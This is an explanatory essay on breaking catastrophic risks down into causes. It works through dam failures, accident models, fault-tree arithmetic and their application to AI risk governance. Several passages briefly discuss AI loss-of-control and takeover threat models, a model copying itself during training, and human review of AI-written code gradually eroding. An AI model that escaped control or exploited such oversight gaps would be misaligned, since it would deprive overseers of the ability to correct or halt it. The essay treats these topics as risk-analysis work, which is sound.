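# Breaking systemic and catastrophic risks down into root causes and structural causes

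## What it means to break a risk down into causes

Breaking a risk down into causes means starting from a bad outcome and working backwards to the conditions that make it possible. Engineers have done this for decades with missiles, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and researchers have since tried it on global catastrophes and advanced AI. The more familiar approach is to describe scenarios in which the outcome happens, and most serious analyses do some of both.

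A dam above a city is a useful example because the outcome is simple. Water runs over the top of the dam, the flow erodes the dam, and the flood kills people in the city. *Flood Overtopping Failure of Dams and Levees* (2019), a US Bureau of Reclamation guide for engineers who estimate dam risks, cites a 1985 count in which this kind of failure, called overtopping, accounted for 34 percent of all dam failures.

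### One dam, described twice

Someone who starts from scenarios could take this list from the Bureau's guide:

- A storm larger than the designers planned for fills the reservoir faster than the spillway (the channel that carries off surplus water) can empty it.
- A spillway gate jams, or the power that lifts it fails.
- Floodwater covers the access road and the operator cannot reach the gate controls.
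- The operator can reach the controls but delays, because opening the gates would flood houses downstream.
- Floating trees and other debris block the spillway.
- The water stays just below the crest, and wind drives waves over it.

None of this is far-fetched. In June 1964 a flood covered the access road at Gibson Dam in Montana while two of the spillway gates stood closed and two only partly open, and staff could not get to the controls. (In that case it made no difference. The water would have gone over the dam with every gate open.)

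The same loss can also be described as a set of causes. Water goes over a dam when more flows in than flows out for long enough to fill the space below the crest. So an analyst can ask what determines the inflow, the outflow and the height of the crest, and who is in a position to notice a problem and act. Jammed gates, lost power, a flooded road, a hesitant operator and a blocked spillway can all reduce the outflow. The analysis should also include a crest that has sunk over the years, which is missing from the list. The storm was one of six items on the list, but a single storm can cut the power, cover the road and wash trees into the reservoir on the same night. Anyone who treats the six items as independent, each with its own small probability, will think the dam much safer than it is.

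The 1889 flood in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, which killed more than 2,200 people, shows how much a one-line scenario can leave out. "A large flood overtops South Fork Dam" is accurate but omits the dam's condition. When the owners rebuilt the dam between 1879 and 1881, they lowered its crest by two feet and put a bridge in the channel leading to the spillway. Screens on the bridge supports, meant to keep fish from escaping, caught debris during the flood and reduced the spillway's capacity. The middle of the dam had settled by about another six inches. Apart from the debris, all of these problems existed before the storm.

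Lewis Link, an engineer who analysed the failure of Louisiana's flood defences after Hurricane Katrina, says in ENR's *As Flood Season Settles In, Experts Shed Light on Dam Safety Problems* that a large share of dam failures come from components failing one after another, and not necessarily from extreme water conditions.

A set of causes also leaves out information, mostly about time, such as how many hours the operator has, what he can see from where he stands, and whether the people in the city are asleep.

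### The terms

A loss is an outcome that the people affected consider unacceptable, here the deaths in the city. A scenario is one sequence of events that ends in a loss.

Authors use "hazard" less consistently. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the dam, that state is water above the crest. Under other conditions, the loss may not occur. At Gibson Dam, water ran over the top for 20 hours, up to 3.2 feet deep, and the dam survived. Many other authors use "hazard" for a source of harm, such as the flood itself or a toxic gas.

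A root cause is the cause at which an analyst stops tracing back, usually because removing it would prevent a recurrence. The stopping point is partly a choice. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, an early-1960s document on the Minuteman nuclear missile, told contractors to stop at the level where they could readily substantiate a probability of failure. That rule is sensible for someone who needs numbers, but it excludes any cause without a known failure rate.

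Investigators who trace a real accident back through its causes often find no single cause at which to stop. In February 2017 the concrete chute of the main spillway at Oroville Dam in California broke up. Managers then let the lake rise over an emergency spillway that had never carried water, the hillside below it eroded quickly, and the authorities evacuated about 188,000 people. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) concluded that the incident had no single root cause and did not follow from a simple chain of events. The team traced it to weak design, poor rock, decades of reviews that described the rock as good, cost pressure and an owner too reliant on its regulators.

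Cost pressure at Oroville is an example of a structural cause, which is a lasting feature of a system, such as an incentive, a dependency or a missing feedback channel, that makes many scenarios possible or more likely. A structural cause need not be necessary or sufficient for any particular accident. Leveson (2013), in *An STPA Primer*, compares such causes to drunk driving, which causes accidents even though many drunk drivers get home safely and many sober drivers crash. She calls these factors "systemic", which is easily confused with the next term.

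Systemic risk is the risk that harm spreads through the connections of a system and disables much of it. The dam would pose a systemic risk if the flooded city housed the control centre for a regional power grid and hospitals three counties away lost power as a result. EU law on AI uses the term differently, for certain large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of severe harm on a worldwide scale, and existential risk is the part of it that threatens extinction or permanent collapse. A dam failure would be far smaller than either, but an analyst would ask much the same questions about all of them.

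### Three ways to take a loss apart

Another dam failure shows the differences between the kinds of decomposition well, partly because none of the six scenarios above covers it. At its Taum Sauk plant in Missouri, the utility Ameren stored up to 1.5 billion gallons of water in a mountaintop reservoir. Pumps filled the reservoir at night, and the plant ran the water back down through turbines when electricity demand was high. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir and its wall collapsed, releasing the water. Rogers and Watkins, of the Missouri University of Science and Technology, blame design and construction flaws, human error, and level sensors that malfunctioned or that staff had wrongly placed and programmed.

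A logical decomposition identifies which combinations of events are enough to produce the loss. At Taum Sauk, the main sensors had to give the control system false readings, and the backup probes, which were meant to shut the plant down if water touched them, had to fail as well. According to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007), employees told the Missouri Highway Patrol that the probes sat so high that the water never reached them. A change to the control logic had also made the pumps stop only if both probes were wet, where previously one wet probe was enough. The failure of a single probe could therefore disable the backup, which before the change would have required both to fail. Engineers record such differences with AND and OR in a diagram called a fault tree, which lets them calculate the result.

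A control-based decomposition identifies the constraint the system should have enforced and explains why it did not. Here the constraint was that the water must stay a safe distance below the top of the wall. The pump controls were supposed to enforce it, but they kept the pumps running because the level they registered was lower than the real one. The same analysis applies one level up, to the managers who supervised the plant. Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse* recounts that the superintendent ordered the level lowered in October 2005 to prevent an overflow, and then felt pressure from people who wanted to know why the plant was producing less electricity. His bosses learned of the lost output quickly, but apparently the lost safety margin did not matter as much to them.

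A structural decomposition identifies lasting conditions that would produce many different scenarios. Every foot of water in the reservoir meant profitable electricity, and nobody was on site at night to make sure it did not overfill. Under those conditions, a stuck valve or a windy night could have led to the same result as the misplaced probes, and lowering the probes would have changed neither condition. This kind of analysis is less precise, however. Many utilities earn more from a full reservoir and never overfill one, so the incentive explains why the plant kept the water close to the rim but not why it overflowed that night.

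### Four models of how accidents happen

Behind each kind of decomposition lies some assumption about how accidents come about, which safety researchers call an accident model.

The oldest model is the chain of events. Herbert Heinrich drew it in 1931 as a row of dominoes, with operator error prominent among them, and later writers added dominoes for supervisors and management. Each event leads directly to the next, as when a car's brakes fail, the car does not stop, and it hits the one in front. The natural remedy is to make some link less likely to fail. Fault trees come from this way of thinking, although they allow for many chains at once. The assumptions are clear in the Minuteman plan's ground rules, which required analysts to treat failures as random and to start from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". At Taum Sauk, staff had moved the safety probes,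 so an analysis on those terms would have started from a design that no longer matched the plant.

James Reason, a British psychologist, proposed a different picture in 1990. Each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in the slices line up. The image has spread well beyond psychology. Greg Baecher, a civil engineer interviewed by ENR, speaks of dam flaws "that align in a malicious combination". Leveson objects that the holes can line up by chance only if they are independent, which they rarely are in real systems. Her example is Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. The scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration and alarms all failed to protect anyone. Pressure to save money had led the plant to cut maintenance, turn off the refrigeration and bring in less qualified staff, so the failures were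 less of a coincidence than they seem when considered separately. An audit two years earlier had noted many of these problems. Leveson's objection applies somewhat less to Reason's own account than to the picture, because he also wrote about decisions by designers and managers that lie dormant for years and weaken several defences.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow classified systems by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that operators do not expect and cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, problems spread too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will have serious accidents sooner or later, however careful its staff are, and that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions. He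 put nuclear plants in this class, but rated dams as tightly coupled and fairly simple. In a structural analysis, these two properties are the causes to look for.

Leveson's own model, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a person, a program or a regulator, acts on some picture of the process it controls. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within its safety constraints, often because that picture no longer matches the process. STAMP covers accidents caused by broken parts and accidents in which every part meets its specification. The second kind usually involves software, which can meet its requirements and still be dangerous if the requirements are wrong. Leveson concedes that STAMP does not produce a neat one-page diagram of an accident. She also claims that STPA finds every cause the older methods find, and more. This is a strong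 claim, and it needs independent testing because she invented the method.

### Where the methods came from

Fault trees date from the early 1960s, when the US Air Force wanted to know how likely a Minuteman missile was to launch by accident. Ericson (1999) credits the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories. Boeing, whose plan cites the Bell study of September 1962 as its source, then adapted the method to airliners. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes, while an event tree works forwards from an initial failure to its possible outcomes. Chemical plants and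 other industries later adopted these methods, and Leveson introduced STAMP in the 2000s. Researchers on global catastrophes later drew fault trees for accidental nuclear war and for the loss of control over AI, and there are now attempts to adapt the nuclear industry's whole approach to AI systems. Jackson and colleagues think the classical methods suit AI poorly without substantial changes, because they assume that analysts can name in advance the ways a system fails.

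### What scenarios are good for

Scenario lists are useful in their own right, not just as a primitive version of causal analysis, because people can rehearse a scenario, which they can't do with a cause such as an incentive. A dam crew, for example, can spend an afternoon practising what to do when the road is under water and half the gates are shut.

Scenarios also record the order of events, which can decide the outcome. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, describes a plane with a faulty antiskid unit landing on a slippery runway in a strong crosswind. The plane starts to slide, and an engine failure at that moment stops the pilot from correcting. If the engine had failed before touchdown, the pilot would have planned the approach around it and taken more care. An ordinary AND gate represents both cases the same way because they involve the same failures.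 The gates that Boeing's engineers added to the basic set include a "priority AND" for such cases.

Telling a story in detail can also reveal causes that an abstract scheme would miss. An analyst with a box labelled "gate does not open" will think of motors and cables, while one who imagines the night of the flood hour by hour is more likely to ask how the operator gets to the gate. This is probably why Jackson and colleagues treat risk modelling for AI as half building scenarios and half estimating likelihood and severity.

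Listing the right scenario does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. In 2014 a team reviewing Oroville Dam essentially identified both of the failures that began there three years later, but ruled them out, largely because it judged them unlikely to release the reservoir. It also relied on a poor assessment of the rock. The Independent Forensic Team also faulted the review procedure for reducing failures to linear chains of events and for leaving out organisational culture and decision-making. It still called the procedure very useful and likely adequate for most dams, but recommended adding other methods for large and complex ones.

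## Choosing the loss, the boundary and the method

An analyst has to decide what counts as a loss before drawing any diagram, and that decision limits what the diagram can show. If the 2014 review team at Oroville Dam had counted a mass evacuation as a loss, as well as the release of the reservoir, it would have had less reason to dismiss the two spillway failures.

### Whose loss it is

The theft of an AI model's weights shows why it matters whose loss the analyst considers. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a company that lets an AI agent write code for its own systems. It lists six losses from the company's point of view, including the loss of intellectual property, which would cover stolen weights. It also notes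 that, for society, the same kind of theft can mean uncontrolled proliferation.

For the company, the loss is complete once the weights have been stolen, so the analyst looks for causes such as weak access controls, a bribed employee or an unmonitored network connection. For society, the theft matters because of what it can lead to, so the analyst has to ask who ends up with the model, what they can do with it and whether anyone can still stop them. In STPA's terms, the company's loss is closer to a hazard for society. Outsiders can also get the model without a theft if the company publishes the weights itself.

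The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary EU code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, commits signatories to protecting their models from theft, but exempts a model if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download. This exemption makes sense only from society's point of view, because the company would still lose its property even though the thieves would gain little that they could not have had for free.

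### Wording the loss

If the wording of a loss names a cause, the analysis will probably miss other causes. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) suggests tracing risks such as "takeover by a misaligned power-seeking AI" back to their causes. "Misaligned" means that the system's goals differ from those its developers intended. The wording suits a study of misalignment, but it is too narrow as a statement of the loss because it leaves out a dictator who seizes power with an obedient AI, and officials who gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. Most people would presumably find those outcomes just as unacceptable.

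The cause does not belong in the wording of a loss if the outcome would be no more acceptable when it came about in another way. For example, "Water from the reservoir kills people in the city" is better wording than "A flood overtops the dam and kills people in the city", because a dam can also fail by eroding from the inside on a dry day.

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm. This definition mostly works because it covers what people can no longer do and how long they have, and leaves open whether a deceptive model, a late alert or a tired reviewer is to blame. The term needs defining because, as they note, some researchers use it only for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary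 deviations from intended behaviour. Without a shared definition, two teams could both analyse "loss of control" competently and have few findings in common.

The wording of a loss can also be too broad. "Harm from AI" does not describe a recognisable state, so an analyst cannot work backwards from it to causes. An analyst may also have good reasons to study only some causes. For example, a company that makes language models does not need to examine every way an election can go wrong. But it should state that restriction when it sets the boundary of the analysis, where readers can see and challenge it.

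### Where the system ends

The boundary separates what analysts try to explain from what they take as given. In STPA, as Koessler and Schuett describe it, the system may include only parts the organisation has some control over. Carlucci and colleagues draw their boundary around the company. It contains the model, the engineers who give it tasks, the people and programs that check its code, the monitoring, and the managers who set the rules. This is much wider than the usual safety evaluation, which tests only the model.

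When a company draws the boundary around itself, competitors and regulators are outside it. If a rival's release date pushes the company to shorten its testing, the company's analysis will include the shorter testing, but the race behind it will appear at most as a background condition. A regulator who draws the boundary around the whole industry can treat the race as something to explain and perhaps to change. Koessler and Schuett count competition that leads companies to cut corners among the particularly important sources of catastrophic risk.

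Carlucci and colleagues accept that the company's perspective appears to understate the stakes. They keep to it because mixing the company and societal levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on. That is a fair reason, but it means their analysis can be used to identify what the company should fix, not to judge whether those fixes are enough for society. An analyst with more time could analyze the company level first, then the societal level, and check which background conditions in the first analysis become causes in the second.

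The EU code also has a boundary problem. It applies to models and not to the products built around them, but its recitals ask developers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the software around a model and the computing power available to it, because both change what the model can do.

### How far down to go

Boeing's missile analysts stopped tracing causes where they could substantiate a probability of failure. For most catastrophic risks, no such figures exist, so analysts need another rule for when to stop. Koessler and Schuett describe one for the fishbone diagram. The diagram branches from a single risk into categories such as equipment, people and management, and then into causes within each. The analyst keeps asking "why?" until the answers are no longer useful.

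Carlucci and colleagues deliberately limited the detail in their STPA model, which has only three controllers: a safety oversight function, a software engineer and the AI agent. They say that breaking monitoring, code review and access control into their parts would have made the model too dense for an exploratory study. At this level of detail, they could find that a shutdown command might come too late, but they could not trace the delay to a particular team or tool.

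Breaking a risk down further can also make it look smaller than it is. Koessler and Schuett warn about this for the risk matrix, a table that rates risks by likelihood and consequence. Dividing a risk more finely adds entries to the table and lowers each one's rating. If an analyst splits "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen" into eight entries, one for each way around a model's safeguards, each may look tolerable even though the overall danger has not changed.

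When tracing structural causes, it is sensible to stop at the level where somebody could have decided differently. If a reviewer missed a flaw, for example, the analysis should continue to the manager who sets the reviewer's workload, but stop before "people get tired", which nobody can change. Analysts will still disagree about where to stop. Carlucci and colleagues expect that others using the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards, so it helps to record each choice and the reason for it.

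### Eight methods

Fault trees, event trees and STPA came up earlier. The other five methods in the table below need a short introduction.

A bow-tie diagram has the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst then adds safeguards on the left to prevent the event and on the right to limit the damage. For a model that copies itself during training, Koessler and Schuett list isolating the training computers from outside networks as a preventive safeguard and automatic searches for copies as a reactive one.

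HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is a workshop in which a group examines a process one part at a time. The leader uses guide words such as "no" and "less" to prompt the group to think of departures from what the designers intended. The group then records possible causes and effects of each departure. At a dam, the group would probably list floating trees blocking the spillway as a cause of "less flow".

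Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of components. For each one, the analyst records how it could fail, why, and how the failure would affect the system. A common extension ranks the failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.

In causal mapping, a group writes down events, draws arrows between those that influence each other, and looks for clusters and feedback loops. Analysts using the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) study ordinary work and ask how small variations in several tasks could combine to cause harm even when every control works as designed.

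| Method | Starts from | Yields | Fits when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Combinations of causes that are enough to produce it, and a probability if the data allow | The event either happens or does not, and analysts can list its causes |
| Event tree | One initial event | The outcomes that follow as each safeguard works or fails | There is a clear trigger and a known order of safeguards |
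| Bow-tie diagram | One unwanted event, with causes and consequences on either side | A simple picture of the safeguards and the gaps between them | Managers or auditors need an overview and the causes interact little |
| HAZOP | Each part of a process and its intended behaviour | A worksheet of deviations, causes and effects | The process has a settled design, as in a chemical plant |
| FMEA | Each component | A list of failures and their effects, sometimes ranked | Components are distinct and mostly fail one at a time |
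| STPA | Losses, hazards and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe control actions and the reasons they might occur | People and software share control, and harm is possible with nothing broken |
| FRAM | The everyday tasks that keep a system running | Ways in which normal variation can add up to harm | Harm builds gradually and analysts can watch the work |
| Causal mapping | An issue and the events people connect with it | A web of influences, usually without probabilities | Feedback, competition or politics matter, and the knowledge is spread over many people |

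Analysts often combine these methods. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pairing, in which an event tree follows the sequence of safeguards and a fault tree supplies the probability that each one fails. The choice of method also depends on whose loss is being analyzed. A fault tree would suit the company worried about its weights, because a theft either happens or does not and the routes are fairly easy to list. It would suit society's loss less well, because that loss depends on how thieves, rivals and governments react to each other. A causal map can at least include those reactions.

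### An early survey for AI companies

Koessler and Schuett, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the first broad attempt to sort these techniques for AI companies. They started from IEC 31010, an international standard that lists popular techniques, and looked for more in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, which gave them over 100 candidates. They dropped techniques that deal only with business losses, neglect rare but extreme events or keep people reliable in routine tasks, along with many developed for hardware.

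Ten techniques remained, several of them for forecasting or rating risks. Among those for finding causes, the authors recommend the fishbone diagram, causal mapping and the bow-tie. They only "encourage" STPA, because it takes a long time to learn and apply, and they advise companies to begin with a bow-tie and use STPA for the complicated parts. They also advise against relying on any single technique. They left out fault trees, event trees, HAZOP and FMEA because they thought these might be too simple for risks in which many events interact.

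The exclusion is less strict than it looks. The survey describes a fishbone diagram as a special type of fault tree, and a bow-tie as effectively a fault tree joined to an event tree. It acknowledges that both have the weakness for which it excluded fault trees and event trees. The survey compares published descriptions of the techniques and gives examples of how a company might use each one, but it offers no evidence that any of them has worked at an AI company.

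The survey's case for leaving out hardware techniques and techniques for routine human tasks is weaker than it was in 2023. Koessler and Schuett wrote that companies should reconsider the hardware techniques if they began using one AI system to keep another in check, and the techniques for routine tasks if employees had to oversee a dangerous system. The 2026 scenario that Carlucci and colleagues put together from public documents includes both an AI that reviews code written by another AI and people who routinely approve an agent's commands. It is debatable whether those agents count as dangerous.

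### Harm that builds up without a failure

Carlucci and colleagues rejected the older methods too. They argue that fault trees, event trees and bow-ties assume a clear trigger, and that they miss dangers that come from parts interacting because they trace a bad outcome to parts that failed. HAZOP assumes a process with a clear intended design and no adversary, and FMEA deals with components individually. They cite Koessler and Schuett for these judgements, so the two papers' objections are not independent.

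To illustrate the concern about triggers, suppose a company's engineers read AI-written code slightly less carefully each month because there is more of it. After two years nobody is really checking the code, but the checking did not fail on any particular day.

This is a serious problem for event trees, which an analyst cannot begin without an initial event, but less of a problem for fault trees, which start from the final outcome. Jackson and colleagues define fault trees to include human errors and external events as well as component failures. Touzet and colleagues sketch one for an election destabilised by AI disinformation, in which one event is human oversight failing to detect the fakes. The misplaced probes at Taum Sauk would also fit into a fault tree, if the analyst knew about them. Even the gradual decline in code review could go in, if the analyst set a threshold, such as reviewers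 missing half the flaws planted as a test.

The reply answers only part of the objection. A fault tree with that threshold would show that review had stopped working, but not what had weakened it, or that the same workload was also weakening the monitoring. Koessler and Schuett's complaint that such trees reduce everything to yes-or-no events in linear chains still applies. Joining the events correctly also takes care. Touzet and colleagues connect theirs with AND and OR but do not group them, so on a literal reading a platform's recommendation algorithm could bring down the election just by amplifying the content. A reasonable compromise is to use a fault tree for the combination of conditions that ends in the loss, and STPA, FRAM or a causal map to explain how each condition came about. Carlucci and colleagues did not try a fault tree on their own scenario, so their paper cannot show how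 much it would have missed.

### What the rules require

Companies that build the most capable models now have legal reasons to do some of this work. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the code of practice is a voluntary way to meet them. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

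A company that signs the code must first identify its risks. It compiles a list from the types of risk in an appendix, considering past incidents and what it knows about similar models. It examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Some risks always go on the list. The company then writes "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and the code lets it decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. Next it must model the risk using "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods" that build on the scenarios, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

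These measures do not specify a single modelling method, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on the state of the art. The requirements for the estimate are just as loose, and accept either a probability distribution calculated from a fault tree or a one-word rating such as "moderate".

The code is more specific about the decision that follows. Companies may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for problems such as weak testing or safeguards that users get around. For the main risks, they must set measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not reached. The tiers must be based on the model's capabilities and may also include estimates of the risk itself. Touzet and colleagues criticise using capability scores in place of risk estimates. They see a capability score as an input to a risk model rather than a result, because it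 leaves out who might attack, whom they would target and how the harm would come about. The code requires companies to consider their risk modelling when they decide, but does not specify how much weight to give it.

One argument for leaving the method open is that the code aims to encourage better techniques, and a rule that fixed one method in 2025 might have committed companies to a poor one for years. However, Touzet and colleagues find that mature industries often require risk modelling in line with international standards.

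California's law, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and is mainly about disclosure. Developers with revenue of $500 million or more must write a detailed safety framework, according to MultiState (2025). Under the law's official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, they must also follow and publish the framework, and describe in it how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that developers must be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. For models that a company uses internally, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives only confidential summaries of the risk assessments, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

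Under these duties, a developer in California has to explain its approach but can choose what that approach is. Carlucci and colleagues find no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI, only preliminary proposals, so the reference to standards does not narrow the choice much. They also conclude that neither SB 53 nor the EU code defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Two companies could therefore comply with both sets of rules after analysing different losses within different boundaries, and their results would not show which company was safer.

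## Building a fault tree and calculating from it

The usual guide to fault trees is Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues' *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) calls the 1981 handbook the leading technical source on the method.

A hypothetical dam has a spillway with two gates, each with its own electric motor. Opening either gate lets out enough water to save the dam, and the motors start when the operator gives a command.

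### Drawing the tree

Engineers call the event at the head of the tree the top event. Here it is water overtopping the dam.

The analyst then asks for the immediate causes, meaning the conditions one step back that are enough to produce the event. This dam overtops if an extreme flood arrives and the spillway does not open. Both conditions have to hold, so they go under an AND gate. The spillway stays shut if both motors fail or if the operator gives no command. Either is enough, so these go under an OR gate. The analyst repeats the question for each new event and stops at the basic events, which the tree does not divide any further. With a figure for each basic event, the tree looks like this:

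- Water overtops the dam (AND)
  - An extreme flood arrives: 0.01 a year
  - The spillway does not open (OR)
    - Both gate motors fail (AND)
      - Motor A fails: 0.02
      - Motor B fails: 0.02
    - The operator gives no command: 0.001

The steps should be small. A motor may fail to turn because it is broken or because it has no electricity, but an analyst who goes straight to "motor fails" will probably look up only how often motors break. The tree above skips the step that separates these two causes, and the omission matters a great deal.

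### Finding the minimal cut sets

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. To find them, the analyst works down from the top, adding events to the same list at every AND gate and starting a separate list for each branch of an OR gate. The invented dam has two:

- extreme flood, motor A fails, motor B fails
- extreme flood, no command from the operator

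A flood, a missing command and a broken motor together would also overtop the dam, but that combination is not minimal because the dam would overtop even if the motor worked.

Even without numbers, the list shows that the operator is a single point of failure once the flood has arrived, because one human failure is enough, while the equipment side requires two. The tree's layout partly hides this because the motors and the operator are under the same gate.

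In a larger tree, the same basic event often appears in several places, and an analyst who calculates gate by gate will treat each appearance as a separate event. Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets first also prevents this mistake, because each event then counts only once in any combination.

### Putting in the probabilities

If events A and B are independent, the formulas for the two gates are:

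- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The OR formula multiplies together each event's probability of not happening and subtracts the result from one. Gates with more inputs work the same way, with one factor for each input.

For the dam, the chance that both motors fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The chance that the spillway does not open is 1 − (0.9996 × 0.999), or about 0.0014. Multiplying this by the flood's frequency of 0.01 a year gives 0.000014 overtoppings a year, or one in about 70,000 years.

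The flood figure is a frequency, measured in floods per year, while the others are probabilities that something fails when it is needed. Multiplying a frequency by a probability gives another frequency. The product of two frequencies has no useful meaning, so each cut set should contain only one.

Large trees can have thousands of cut sets, and analysts usually take a shortcut called the rare-event approximation. They calculate the probability of each minimal cut set and add them up:

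P(top event) ≈ P(C₁) + P(C₂) + P(C₃) + …

Here C₁, C₂ and so on are the minimal cut sets. For the dam the sum is 0.000004 + 0.00001, which is again 0.000014. The shortcut overestimates the probability, which is the cautious direction, because it counts twice the cases in which two cut sets occur together. The error is small for rare events, which hardly ever occur together, but too large for common ones. Two independent events with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5 add up to 0.9, but the true chance of at least one is 0.7. Three events at 0.4 each add up to 1.2, which is impossible for a probability.

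Dependence between events is a more serious problem. The general formula for an AND gate is P(A) × P(B given A). The simple product, P(A) × P(B), is correct only if A does not make B more likely. When one cause can produce both failures, the simple product is too low, sometimes by a factor of hundreds. A shared cause affects an OR gate much less. It makes the failures overlap, so the OR formula gives a result that is a little too high. The errors that matter are therefore in the AND gates, which fault trees use to represent backup equipment.

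### Asking which events matter most

An importance measure ranks the basic events by how much they contribute to the top event. Reliabilityweb's *Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analysis Based on Method of Cut Sets* describes three common ones.

Birnbaum importance is the top event's probability if a component is certain to fail, minus its probability if the component is certain to work. If the operator never gives the command, the dam overtops in every extreme flood, so the probability of overtopping is 0.01 a year. If the operator always gives it, the probability drops to 0.000004. The operator's Birnbaum importance is therefore almost 0.01, about fifty times that of either motor, which is about 0.0002.

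A basic event's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing that basic event. The missing command accounts for about 71 percent and each motor for about 29 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because the motors are in the same cut set. Criticality importance is the basic event's Birnbaum importance times its probability, divided by the top event's probability. For this dam it gives nearly the same percentages.

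On these figures, the owner should spend money on improving the command, perhaps by adding a float switch that opens the gates automatically, before buying better motors. But the ranking covers only events in the tree, so any cause the analyst left out counts as having zero importance.

### Running forward from the flood

An event tree for the same dam starts with the extreme flood and has four paths:

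- The operator gives no command, and the dam overtops: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 a year.
- The operator gives the command, motor A works, and a gate opens.
- The operator gives the command, motor A fails, motor B works, and a gate opens.
- The operator gives the command, both motors fail, and the dam overtops: 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000004 a year.

The two bad paths again add up to about 1.4 in 100,000. Adding them introduces no error because they cannot both happen in the same flood.

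The event tree can also continue past the overtopping to cover whether the wall erodes (at Gibson Dam it did not), whether anyone warns the city, and whether there is time to leave. The fault tree above stops at the hazard, before the loss.

The probability of each branch in an event tree also depends on everything earlier on its path. For motor B, the analyst has to ask how likely it is to fail during an extreme flood when motor A has already failed. Asking the question that way makes the analyst less likely to write down 0.02 without thinking.

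In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) reviewed the NRC's use of both methods and thought it pointless to argue about which is better. They reasoned that a real reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from first fault to final outcome, and that every method selects a manageable number of them. They acknowledged that yes-or-no events represent some things poorly, since a valve can leak, and a fire can be small or large and burn for minutes or hours.

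### When failures share a cause

Suppose a tenth of the motor failures on the invented dam are what engineers call common-cause failures, in which one cause stops both motors. For example, the same crew may have used the wrong grease on both, or the manufacturer may have made the same mistake twice. A simple way to include these failures is to split each motor's 0.02 chance of failure into 0.018 for faults of its own and 0.002 for shared faults. The chance of losing both motors is then about 0.002 + (0.018 × 0.018), or 0.0023, nearly six times the earlier figure. The dam now overtops 3.3 times in 100,000 years.

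If the storm that causes the flood also has a 0.3 probability of cutting the power to both motors, the spillway fails in about 30 percent of extreme floods, and the dam overtops about 3 times in 1,000 years.

| Assumption about the motors | Chance the spillway stays shut in an extreme flood | Overtopping per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 0.0014 | 1.4 in 100,000 | about 70,000 years |
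| A tenth of their failures are shared | 0.0033 | 3.3 in 100,000 | about 30,000 years |
| The storm can also cut the power to both | 0.30 | 3 in 1,000 | about 330 years |

The last estimate is more than 200 times the first, although the motors themselves are no less reliable. The importance ranking has also changed. The power cut now accounts for about 99 percent of the risk and the missing command for less than 1 percent. Motors ten times as reliable would therefore barely change the estimate, while a backup generator would help far more. If the generator failed one time in twenty, the chance of overtopping would fall to about 2 in 10,000 a year, as long as the flood could not also reach the generator.

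The 0.3 is deliberately large, but much rarer shared causes can also matter. Both motors fail independently in 4 out of 10,000 floods, so a shared cause that stops both equally often doubles the risk from the motors. Adding a second backup makes the product of the independent failure probabilities smaller, so an even rarer shared cause is enough to dominate the result. When the calculated probability of failure for a system with several backups is very low, a reader should therefore look for shared causes before checking the figures for the components.

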